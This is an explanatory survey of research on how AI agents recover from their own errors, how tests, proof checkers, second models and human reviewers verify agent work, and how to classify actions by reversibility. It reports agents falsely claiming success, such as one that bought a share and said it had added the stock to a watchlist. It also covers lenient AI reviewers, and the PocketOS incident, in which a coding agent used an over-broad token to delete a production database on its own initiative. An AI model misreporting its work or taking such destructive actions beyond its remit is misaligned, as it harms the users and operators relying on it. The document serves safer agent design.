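Recovery can also be much worse than the success rate suggests. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) gave models half-finished plans that contained errors and asked them to diagnose the errors and revise the plans. The revised plans completed about nine in ten tasks, but even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged only 69 out of 100 for the soundness of its plans, diagnoses and repairs, and 67 when errors had spread over several rounds. Another language model gave most of these scores, and it agreed exactly with human markers about 81 per cent of the time. Redundant tool calls were the hardest errors to diagnose, since they rarely cause anything to fail. *UndoBench* (2026) reports a similar gap. Agents completed 83.5 per cent of tasks in normal conditions, but recovered in only 46.7 per cent of those when the researchers injected a fault.

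### Building a fair test

Comparing how often two agents recover in their own runs can be misleading, because the weaker agent may make more errors that are easy to fix. A fair test gives every agent the same error in the same state.

Dokme and colleagues started with natural errors. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks from AppWorld, the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which agents carry out scripted requests with software tools. A program replayed all 4,568 runs, including the successful ones, and flagged changes that departed from the reference solution. The researchers then selected 129 errors by a fixed procedure that did not depend on how any model later recovered. They reviewed 27 individually and relied on the program and an AI scan for the rest, so a few may be acceptable alternatives to the reference solution.

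Natural errors matter because planted ones are often easier to see. A typical planted fault makes a tool call fail, but an agent that mistakenly switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the tool call succeeded.

For each error, the researchers saved a checkpoint, which held the state of the environment just after the error and the history visible to the agent. Before every run, the harness restored a fresh copy and verified it. Only the help then varied:

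- With no help, the agent simply continued.
- With a notice, it also read one sentence saying that an earlier action was a mistake.
- With the location, it learned which action that was.
- With a repair plan, it learned what the action had changed, how to undo it if the researchers had found a way, and when to involve the user.

The researchers also tried to determine in advance whether each error could be fixed. For 57 checkpoints, they carried out a fix on the restored copy. For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available operation could produce the required state. The other 57 remained unknown. These labels help distinguish agents that leave an unfixable error alone from agents that miss an easy repair.

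### Few complete recoveries, even with a plan

A recovery counted as complete if the error was gone at the end, nothing protected had changed and the task was finished. In customer-service tasks, the agent also had to achieve the user's goal, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error.

Twelve models produced 5,760 runs. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did best, recovering completely in 16 per cent of unaided runs and 27 per cent of runs with a plan.

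| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

These rates include errors that could not be fixed. On the 37 customer-service and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54 per cent of recoveries with a plan, but six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10 per cent. Of all 57 errors with a known fix, 12 were not corrected by any model, whatever help it had. GPT-6.1-sol ran at a low reasoning setting and did not attempt the AppWorld errors, so its figures do not show the best that a current model can do.

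For most models, an alarm made no difference, even when it identified which action was wrong. Eleven of the twelve models corrected no customer-service errors until they were given a plan. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, whose rate of complete recovery in those tasks rose with each level of help, from 21 to 24, 29 and 34 per cent. A builder who adds an error detector to a weaker agent should therefore also tell the agent how to repair the error, or have the harness carry out the repair.

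Even then the repair may not last. In a test on 18 BFCL errors, the harness made the correction before the agent continued. In 20 of 180 runs, the agent undid the correction at least once, and 17 runs ended with the error back in place. The harness needs to check the repaired state again when the agent finishes.

Failed attempts also increase the number of model calls per recovery. On the customer-service and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls for every complete recovery and Llama 3.3 70B used 415, counting the calls in runs that failed.

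### Telling the user

An agent that silently corrects a customer's account leaves the customer misinformed about what happened. Dokme and colleagues therefore reject silent repairs, but they let the agent fix the error before reporting it, because the correction only restores the customer's own settings.

Without a plan, most models rarely told the user about their errors. On the 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74 per cent of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6 per cent. A plan made many models more likely to admit an error but not much better at repairing it. With a plan, the small model gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61 per cent of runs and corrected it in none.

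Some firms will want the customer to agree before the agent changes anything again, and requiring this would make a large difference to the scores. In repeated runs on the same 18 errors, GPT-6.1-sol made 32 complete recoveries out of 54 when it had the location of the error, but only 2 of them would have counted if it had needed consent first. With a plan that reminded it to ask, 43 of its 44 recoveries would still have counted. The model can ask for consent, but a firm that wants it to should say so explicitly. Asking also takes longer. In the main study, complete recoveries took a median of 15 model calls with a plan and 11 without one.

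### Errors that close the way back at once

Some errors are impossible to repair as soon as the agent makes them. The researchers traced 30 of the BFCL runs state by state to find when each error stopped being fixable. In 14 runs, the error was still fixable at the end. In nine, they could identify the step that made repair impossible, and it was always the erroneous action itself. The remaining seven were unclear.

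In one of the nine, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The test required the order book to look as it had before the order, which was impossible because the trading system could cancel an order but not remove it from the record.

"Impossible" here means impossible to erase. Only a check before the call could have kept the order out of the record. Cancelling the order might still have satisfied the user, and an operator may reasonably count that as a repair.

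### Does it matter whose error it is?

Most agents in *SecondChance* inherited another model's error, so their results may not show how well they handle their own. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, which work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. They restored the agents to points in their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the decisive error. Without help, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 23.7 per cent of cases and GPT 5.5 in 21.7 per cent. No open-weight model except Kimi-K3 exceeded 5 per cent. These results suggest that inheriting errors is not the main reason for the low recovery rates in *SecondChance*. The test used only runs that had failed the first time, so it left out errors that the agents had already fixed.

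No agent recovered from a point 25 steps after the error. The harness kept only the last 20 screenshots, so by then the agents could no longer see what they had done. When a task involved several apps, they often changed what was on the screen and never returned to the app where the error began. A hint that gave the error's location and type raised recovery by up to 20 points. The location helped more here than in *SecondChance*, perhaps because the hint also named the type of error.

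Agents may also fail to go back because nobody asks them to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called RETRACE. They took successful runs by computer-use agents, pushed the agent off course for one or five steps, and checked whether it returned to the earlier state. A return counted only if the screen matched that state and the remaining steps of the original run completed the task when replayed.

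Agents that carried on without being told to return to the target state rarely did so. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-weight agent tested, returned less than 1 per cent of the time on average. Explicitly telling agents to return and showing them an image of that state raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average. General-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most.

The rate without instructions is low partly because of the scoring. An agent fails this test if it notices the problem and reaches the goal by another route, without returning to the earlier state. Going back also helps only if the agent does it well. When the researchers added a recovery step to ordinary tasks, Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3 to 71.8 per cent, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9 to 51.6. Both changes are small given only two runs each.

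### Robots that can try again

Robots controlled by language models recover much more often. In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots on 12 benchmarks and stated the purpose of each action. A second copy of the model judged whether each action had achieved its purpose. The robots recovered from 38.9 per cent of 12,163 failed actions within ten further actions, and from 57.7 per cent by the end of the episode.

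The robot recovered from 64 per cent of failed grasps, which it can usually just retry, but from only 36 per cent of alignment failures, such as a plug left beside its socket. About four fifths of the failed actions came from a single benchmark, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark.

Trying again does not help if the plan is wrong. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, built around hidden traps such as a lock that opens only when the key turns anticlockwise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt in half of the runs, and in 87 per cent of those successes it made and repaired an error.

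The best models struggled mainly with working out the cause. On traps where a first attempt had failed, telling them the hidden cause raised success from 43 to 93 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 29 to 71 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached only 61 per cent with the same information, because it also had trouble handling the objects.

In one task, the robot had to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid. Opus 5.5 noticed that the arm kept stopping early, decided that the arm had reached the bottom of the box, and let go. It then reported that the cubes were in place, although they were lying on the lid. Its checks relied on the same wrong assumption as its work, so an instruction to verify every condition of the goal raised its success on such tasks only from 0 to 13 per cent. When it knew the cause of the problem, it succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

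Robots also damaged their own finished work, for example by knocking over blocks while closing a lid. This happened in about a third of Opus 5.5's attempts and half of GPT-6 Astra's, on the tasks that recorded it. Across models, agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of those cases. Xie and colleagues wrote instructions that made the agent recheck each completed step whenever it finished a new one, test its assumptions with small reversible movements, and change something important before each retry. With these instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol's rate of full restoration rose from 25 to 60 per cent, and its rate of success within three attempts rose from 75 to 90 per cent.

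### Why the recovery rates differ

The table compares the rates without help. The figure for *LEAF* is the share of GPT-6 Astra's runs containing an error in which it repaired the error within the first attempt.

| Study | Source of the error | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dokme and colleagues | Mostly another model | Error undone, task finished, user told where there is one | 16% (best model) |
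| Hu and colleagues | The agent's own failed run | Every requirement of the task met | 24% (best model) |
| Bang and colleagues | Planted by the researchers | Return to the earlier state | Under 1% (EvoCUA-32B) |
| Xie and colleagues | The agent's own, caused by a trap | Task finished | 46% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Du and colleagues | The agent's own | The failed step made good, even if the task later fails | 58% (GPT-6 Astra) |

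Part of the gap arises because some errors are easier to see than others. A dropped object shows up in the next camera image, but a wrong database entry may never appear again. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured this effect by injecting faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91 per cent of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in 59 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27 per cent of trials with no injected fault, so the 59 per cent overstates how many wrong values they recognised. Instructing the agents to check every result made no difference.

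The consequences of an error also last longer in software. A robot that misses a cup can usually reach for it again, and the first attempt leaves no trace. But if a software agent makes a wrong payment, making a second one does not cancel the first. The agent has to find the old record and reverse it before continuing, and sometimes the system offers no way to do so.

Scoring can change the result as much as either of these. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81 per cent of the errors with a known fix and completed 54 per cent of the recoveries. In the same runs, the rates over all the errors it attempted were 43 and 27 per cent. A vendor could truthfully quote any of the four figures, so a buyer should ask which errors the rate includes and what the agent had to do to succeed.

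### A protocol for testing your own agent

An operator can run a small version of these tests on a copy of the system, with test accounts in place of real customers.

1. Collect errors from the agent's own logs. Include runs that passed, and find the errors by comparing the final state with what it should have been.
2. Save the state and the agent's history just after each error. Restore a fresh copy for every run and verify it before the agent starts.
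3. Have a person carry out a fix on the copy. Label each error as fixable, impossible to fix or unknown, and decide what the agent should do about the impossible ones, such as limiting the harm and telling the user.
4. Run the agent several times with no help, with a notice, with the location and with a repair plan.
5. Add some checkpoints without an error, and give the agent a false notice in some of them. *SecondChance* had no such cases, so it could not show how often a warning leads an agent to "repair" something that works.
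6. At the end of each run, score separately whether the error is gone, whether anything else has changed, whether the task is finished and whether the user received a true account. If the firm requires consent, score that too.

How much help the agent needs to recover indicates what to build. If telling it about the error is enough, it needs a better detector. If it also needs a plan, the operator can write repair instructions for the common errors or have the harness carry them out. If it fails even with a plan, the repair has to come from a person or a rollback. Errors that can't be fixed need a check before the agent acts.

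A test with a few dozen errors is enough to detect large weaknesses but not small differences between agents. GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 20 of 37 errors, or 54 per cent, which is compatible with a true rate from about 38 to 69 per cent.

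## Checking an agent's work from outside

An agent that reviews its own finished work without help usually changes little. A verifier can do better because it may have information that the agent lacks, such as the number of files in a folder. It may also have an easier job, because many answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes an instant.

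*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that outside information helps a model correct its answers. ChatGPT answered factual questions, searched Google for evidence, critiqued its answers based on what it found and revised them, for up to three rounds. On one set of questions, its score rose from 51.8 to 62.0 per cent with the search engine, but only to 55.2 per cent when it relied on memory for evidence. On questions that require combining several facts, its score rose from 32.7 to 40.3 per cent with the search engine, but only to 33.1 per cent without it.

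The tool made less difference in mathematics, where it ran short programs that the model had written to solve each problem. ChatGPT's score on grade-school problems rose from 72.5 to 78.2 per cent with the tool and to 77.0 per cent without it. The score of an older model, text-davinci-003, fell from 84.0 to 80.7 per cent on another set of word problems, with or without the tool. The tool probably helped less because a program can run without errors and still add up the wrong numbers, so running it reveals less about an answer than a search reveals about a fact.

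Verifiers differ in how strongly a pass indicates that the agent's work is correct. The strongest are programs that apply fixed rules, and the weakest depend on the judgement of a model or a busy person.

### Proof checkers and compilers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In September 2026, *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents must have made many errors along the way, but nobody had to find them because a computer checked the final proof.

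A proof checker doesn't establish that a theorem is the one people wanted. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that the core of the proof checker Lean verifies the proof of a statement, but the statement may still come from the language model. OpenAI's theorem was about a fluid pushed by an outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof for a fluid with no such force, as Terence Tao described that month. A computer can check both proofs, but people have to decide which theorem answers their question.

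The main drawback is that the task must be stated in a formal language, which is impossible for most of what agents do. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a well-handled complaint. For software, a compiler offers a weaker version of the same check. It translates a program into a form the computer can run, and rejects programs that break the rules of the language. This takes seconds and catches misspelt names and values of the wrong type, but it doesn't catch a program that follows the rules and deletes the wrong folder.

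### Tests

A test runs the work on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It catches wrong results and broken functions, but only in the cases somebody thought to include. Running tests usually takes little time or compute, so most of the effort goes into writing them.

Cuadron and Gupta studied chains of coding requests in which agents declared a request done once their own tests passed. Those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed error. An agent that misunderstands a request will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests, so the tests should come from whoever made the request, or at least from someone who has not seen the agent's solution.

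The harness also has to make the agent use the checks. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on computer-aided design tasks. When they worked in a single pass, 22 of 156 attempts were silent failures, in which the agent reported success on work that was wrong. Two set-ups with enforced checks reduced this to 5 and 4. When the harness gave agents the feedback but did not enforce the rule for claiming success, 68 per cent of their success claims were correct, compared with 96 per cent when it enforced the rule.

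### Re-reading the real state of the system

After an action, the harness can query the system directly instead of relying on the tool's reply. This catches actions that never happened and actions that had the wrong effect. It also catches actions that went through even though the tool reported an error or a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines this last case, in which an agent that believes the report repeats the action.

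A query takes little effort, but somebody has to decide what to look up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs about company accounts. The briefs contained planted errors, and the reviewer could look up individual lines of the original statements. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The errors it missed were in lines it had not looked up, and nine lookups were enough to expose every planted error. If a full set of queries is that short, the harness should run all of them instead of letting the reviewer choose.

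The checker also needs something independent to compare the result with. Checking the 200 contracts against the outdated spreadsheet, for example, would have found nothing wrong.

### A second model

A second model can judge things that are hard to turn into a test, such as whether a report answers the question. This requires one more model call, and people and agents spend time on its false alarms. It is much less reliable than the checks above.

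Cuadron and Gupta had ten recent models review 2,180 implementations of coding requests, half of which were wrong. The models judged 53 per cent correctly, barely better than chance. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, were lenient, accepting 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were strict, rejecting 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

A check can still be useful if its false alarms are infrequent. In a separate test, Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected some correct work and asked the agent to repair it. The work still passed its tests afterwards in about 98 per cent of cases. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, but rejecting one in two cancelled most of the benefit of the check. The strict reviewers rejected close to half of the correct submissions.

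*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) shows which errors model reviewers tend to find. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original requests, found 58 per cent of the factual errors and 53 per cent of the inconsistencies, but only 21 per cent of the missing functions. So a reviewer may overlook omissions even when it can see the original request. Fewer than a third of its findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real defects. The study was small, and an unaudited automatic matcher did the scoring.

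*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no requirements to compare the work with can only check code against itself. The reviewer may notice that one function contradicts another, but not that both do something the customer never wanted.

### Why two checkers can miss the same error

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors. Of 1,000 errors, the first check lets 100 through. If the second check fails independently of the first, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1 per cent of all errors get past both. If it has exactly the same weaknesses as the first, it misses all 100.

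Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of errors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both miss rates at 10 per cent, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which is 1 per cent when ρ is 0 and 10 per cent when ρ is 1.

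The correlation between language models is well above zero. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that a panel of k is worth:

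effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, where ρ is the correlation between judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation was lower, at 0.21, and ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Choosing a checker from another developer, the usual remedy, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on whether statements were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent for different-family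 pairs. With another method, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

A more accurate checker is often a better choice than one that is merely different. Under the formula, when both miss rates are 10 per cent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving both miss rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0 per cent.

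Song's results fit this. One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer.

Checkers can also fail together because they read the same thing. If three reviewers rely on the same outdated spreadsheet, they will all approve the same wrong destination, whichever models they use. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) concludes from tests of AI monitors that approve payments that a system should count independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

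An operator can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors by running both on a set of known errors and counting those that neither finds. Multiplying their separate miss rates will usually underestimate this figure, because it assumes the checkers miss errors independently.

### A human reviewer

A person can catch errors that no written requirement covers. A customer who asked for a report, for example, knows whether it is the one they wanted. People can also question the goal, or decide that an action that passes every test is still a bad idea. But their attention is limited, and agents now produce work faster than people can read it.

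*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, and by then about 90 per cent of them were written with AI. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Automated review replaced some human review. The researchers conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, not by reviewing faster.

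This did not cause an obvious rise in errors. Per developer, changes that reversed an earlier change grew by a factor of 1.4, while changes overall grew by a factor of 1.8. But that measure includes only the errors somebody found, and a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have seen no problem or may have barely looked.

Other studies also suggest that human review is limited. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the accepted changes that a person had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen since early 2024, both for changes made with AI and for those made without it.

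Having AI review code doesn't remove the burden either, according to the survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of the developers surveyed, 89 per cent said they check whether the AI's comments are valid.

A firm that requires a person to approve everything may get approvals with little scrutiny. It is better to let programs check what they can and reserve human review for actions that are hard to undo and for questions of intent. It is also worth tracking how often reviewers approve without comment and what share of planted errors they catch.

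### Good feedback is not enough

Finding an error is useful only if the agent can act on the finding. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do this when the feedback was close to ideal. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the right answer and, when available, the full solution, then explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. The model being tested had up to ten attempts.

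All five models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, even the best models were 15 to 25 points short. Another model classified Claude's remaining errors and attributed 63 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to use clear and correct feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong. The model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject and the length of the problem did not explain the behaviour.

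Detailed feedback was still far better than simple right-or-wrong feedback. Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73 per cent of the AIME problems when it was given explanations, and about 47 per cent when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

In that study, a model wrote the feedback, so some of it was faulty. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact number of words or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. They tested 19 models on 480 cases for each of three kinds of rule.

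The average success rate ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 per cent, so the strongest recent models follow simple, exact feedback almost perfectly. Size alone did not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8 per cent of cases and Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, in 56.0 per cent. Llama's lead did not come from better first drafts either. When it and three other small models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded in 76 to 85 per cent of cases and the others in 8 to 34 per cent.

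Between 79 and 90 per cent of the failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and runs that had repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed. Deleting the earlier drafts from the input helped two models stop repeating themselves far more often, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. A harness can easily detect a repeated output, and should treat it as a reason to try another method or hand the task to a person.

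Feedback on real work is rarely so complete. Cuadron and Gupta tested minimal feedback by telling the agent, after each failed request, only that verification had failed and giving it one chance to repair the work. The share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 per cent on average, although the repairs also broke a working function in 3 to 9 per cent more of the chains. Restarting the agent without the message did not help. When they repeated the message after every failed repair for two models, the share of errors repaired rose from 30 per cent to between 54 and 59 per cent over eight rounds, with little gain after the fourth. Telling the agent once which tests had failed worked as well as about three rounds of the minimal message.

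*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. The documentation may be out of date, part of a request may get lost, a tool may crash or return its result in an unexpected form, or two sources may conflict. Every task can still be solved, for example by trying again, using another tool or comparing sources. The best of twelve models solved 51 per cent. After the first failed tool call, every model most often called the same tool again.

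The researchers then gave five models a second chance at the tasks they had failed in a sample of 200. The models could often work around a problem once they knew what it was. A short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised the success rate by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without further information raised it by 3.5 to 11.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 77.5 per cent with the hint and 53.5 per cent with the extra rounds.

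The researchers had created the faults, so they knew what to put in the hint. A real harness has to work that out, but it can often give the agent more information than it does now, such as the name of the failed test, the expected and actual values, or a notice that a tool's format has changed. More information won't always be enough. In *SecondChance*, most models could not repair an error even when they knew which action had caused it, because undoing damage takes more than finding another way to reach an answer.

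### Matching the check to the error

Most agents need several kinds of check. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists errors that a verifier should look for when an agent works through a screen, including wrong values, unreported substitutions and reports of actions that never happened. The table combines some of these with the errors discussed above. The agent must not be able to alter any of the checks a builder chooses.

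| Error | Check to use first | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formed code or a value of the wrong type | Compiler or format check | A valid command that does the wrong thing |
| A false step in a formal proof | Proof checker | A theorem that is not the one people wanted |
| A wrong result or a broken function | Tests written by the requester | Cases that nobody tested |
| A command that differs from the agent's plan | Comparison with the written plan before the command runs | A wrong plan |
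| A report of an action that never happened | Query of the system's real state | Side effects in places the query does not cover |
| An invented or misquoted fact | Lookup in the original source | An error in the source |
| A forgotten requirement or a silent substitution | Item-by-item comparison with the original request, by a program or a second model | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| A wrong assumption behind both the work and its check | Evidence from a source the agent did not use | An error that both sources share |
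| A misunderstood goal | The person who made the request | Small errors in a large piece of work |

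## Making actions reversible before an agent takes them

Even good checks miss errors, and many errors leave no time to step in. How much harm an error does then depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A tool's builder usually has to settle this in advance. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, gives the example of a command that deletes a database. The command destroys the information needed to undo it, so writing the undo afterwards is too late. CoAgent tools therefore have three parts. One saves what an undo will need, such as a copy of the database, another performs the action, and a third can restore the earlier state.

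### Listing and classing the actions

The first step is to list every action the agent can take. The list should cover everything its accounts and keys allow, because an agent that can run commands is not limited to the tools it was meant to use. For each action, the operator asks what would restore the earlier state, who could do it and how long they would have. The answers sort the actions into four groups:

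- **Undoable at once**, such as an edit to a file whose earlier versions the system keeps.
- **Undoable for a limited time**, such as a deletion that hides the data for 48 hours before destroying it.
- **Open only to compensation**, such as a charge to a customer's card. A refund returns the money, but both payments stay on the record.
- **Final**, such as an email that somebody has read, or the overwriting of a file that has no copy.

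*Revisable by Design* (2026), which proposes similar groups, traces the idea to sagas, a 1987 method for long database transactions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) presents a more detailed scheme of five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
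| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, leads to a state the user accepts | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights and passwords | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it, as with a disclosed secret or data destroyed without a copy | Never act without explicit permission |

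An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action with a limited undo period can therefore be R1 only during that period, and only if the agent itself can use the undo. Any unclassified tool counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use, and labelled 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. But these are draft labels, written with the help of AI, and they proved hard to reproduce. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and agreed with the draft in 75 of 148 cases but chose a more severe class in 67. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, only one kept that label. The differences arose partly from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders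 might have seen the change, so an operator should record those assumptions beside each class.

The researchers also went through 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how often their scheme would have made the agent ask for permission. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times under a simple rule of asking before every change. The scheme did better in 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. It would have stopped that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the simple rule. It caught the 11 extra cases because it treated visiting a web page as a way for data to leak out. The researchers did not rerun the agents, so they could not observe what would have happened after the pause.

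### Why an action has no fixed class

The same action can be easy to undo in one program and impossible in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from a rich-text editor. All three restored the text when the page had saved the latest draft on the user's computer.

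Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what other people do afterward. In the researchers' tests, restoring a file from a copy made before the agent's edit worked as long as nobody had changed the file since. If a colleague had edited another paragraph, restoring the copy erased that edit. A method that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's, and it left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. An undo should therefore check for later changes before reversing anything.

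Restoring a backup does not undo a disclosure once outsiders have read it. A public message can therefore be fully reversed only until someone reads it, which may happen seconds after the agent posts it.

### PocketOS and the missing undo

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

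*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) includes an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, of an agent doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane says the agent found a mismatch in its login details and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. The deletion took about nine seconds. When asked about it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

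Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token, a long-lived key for giving Railway commands, stored on the user's machine. It used the token to send one request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and the API carried it out. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose.

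If a person had deleted the same volume on Railway's website, they would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Abdelwahab explained how this soft delete works in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The system checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the account has one set up. It then records when the deletion is due and emails the administrators. If somebody cancels within 48 hours, the system restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data.

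The API deleted volumes without the 48-hour wait. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the command deletes a volume permanently, but an agent that acts on a guess may never read the manual. Railway also knew about the gap. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). An employee replied that the wait applied only to the website and that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

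PocketOS was luckier. Crane first reported that the volume's backups and three months of reservations were also lost. On 26 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting involved. The disruption lasted about 30 hours.

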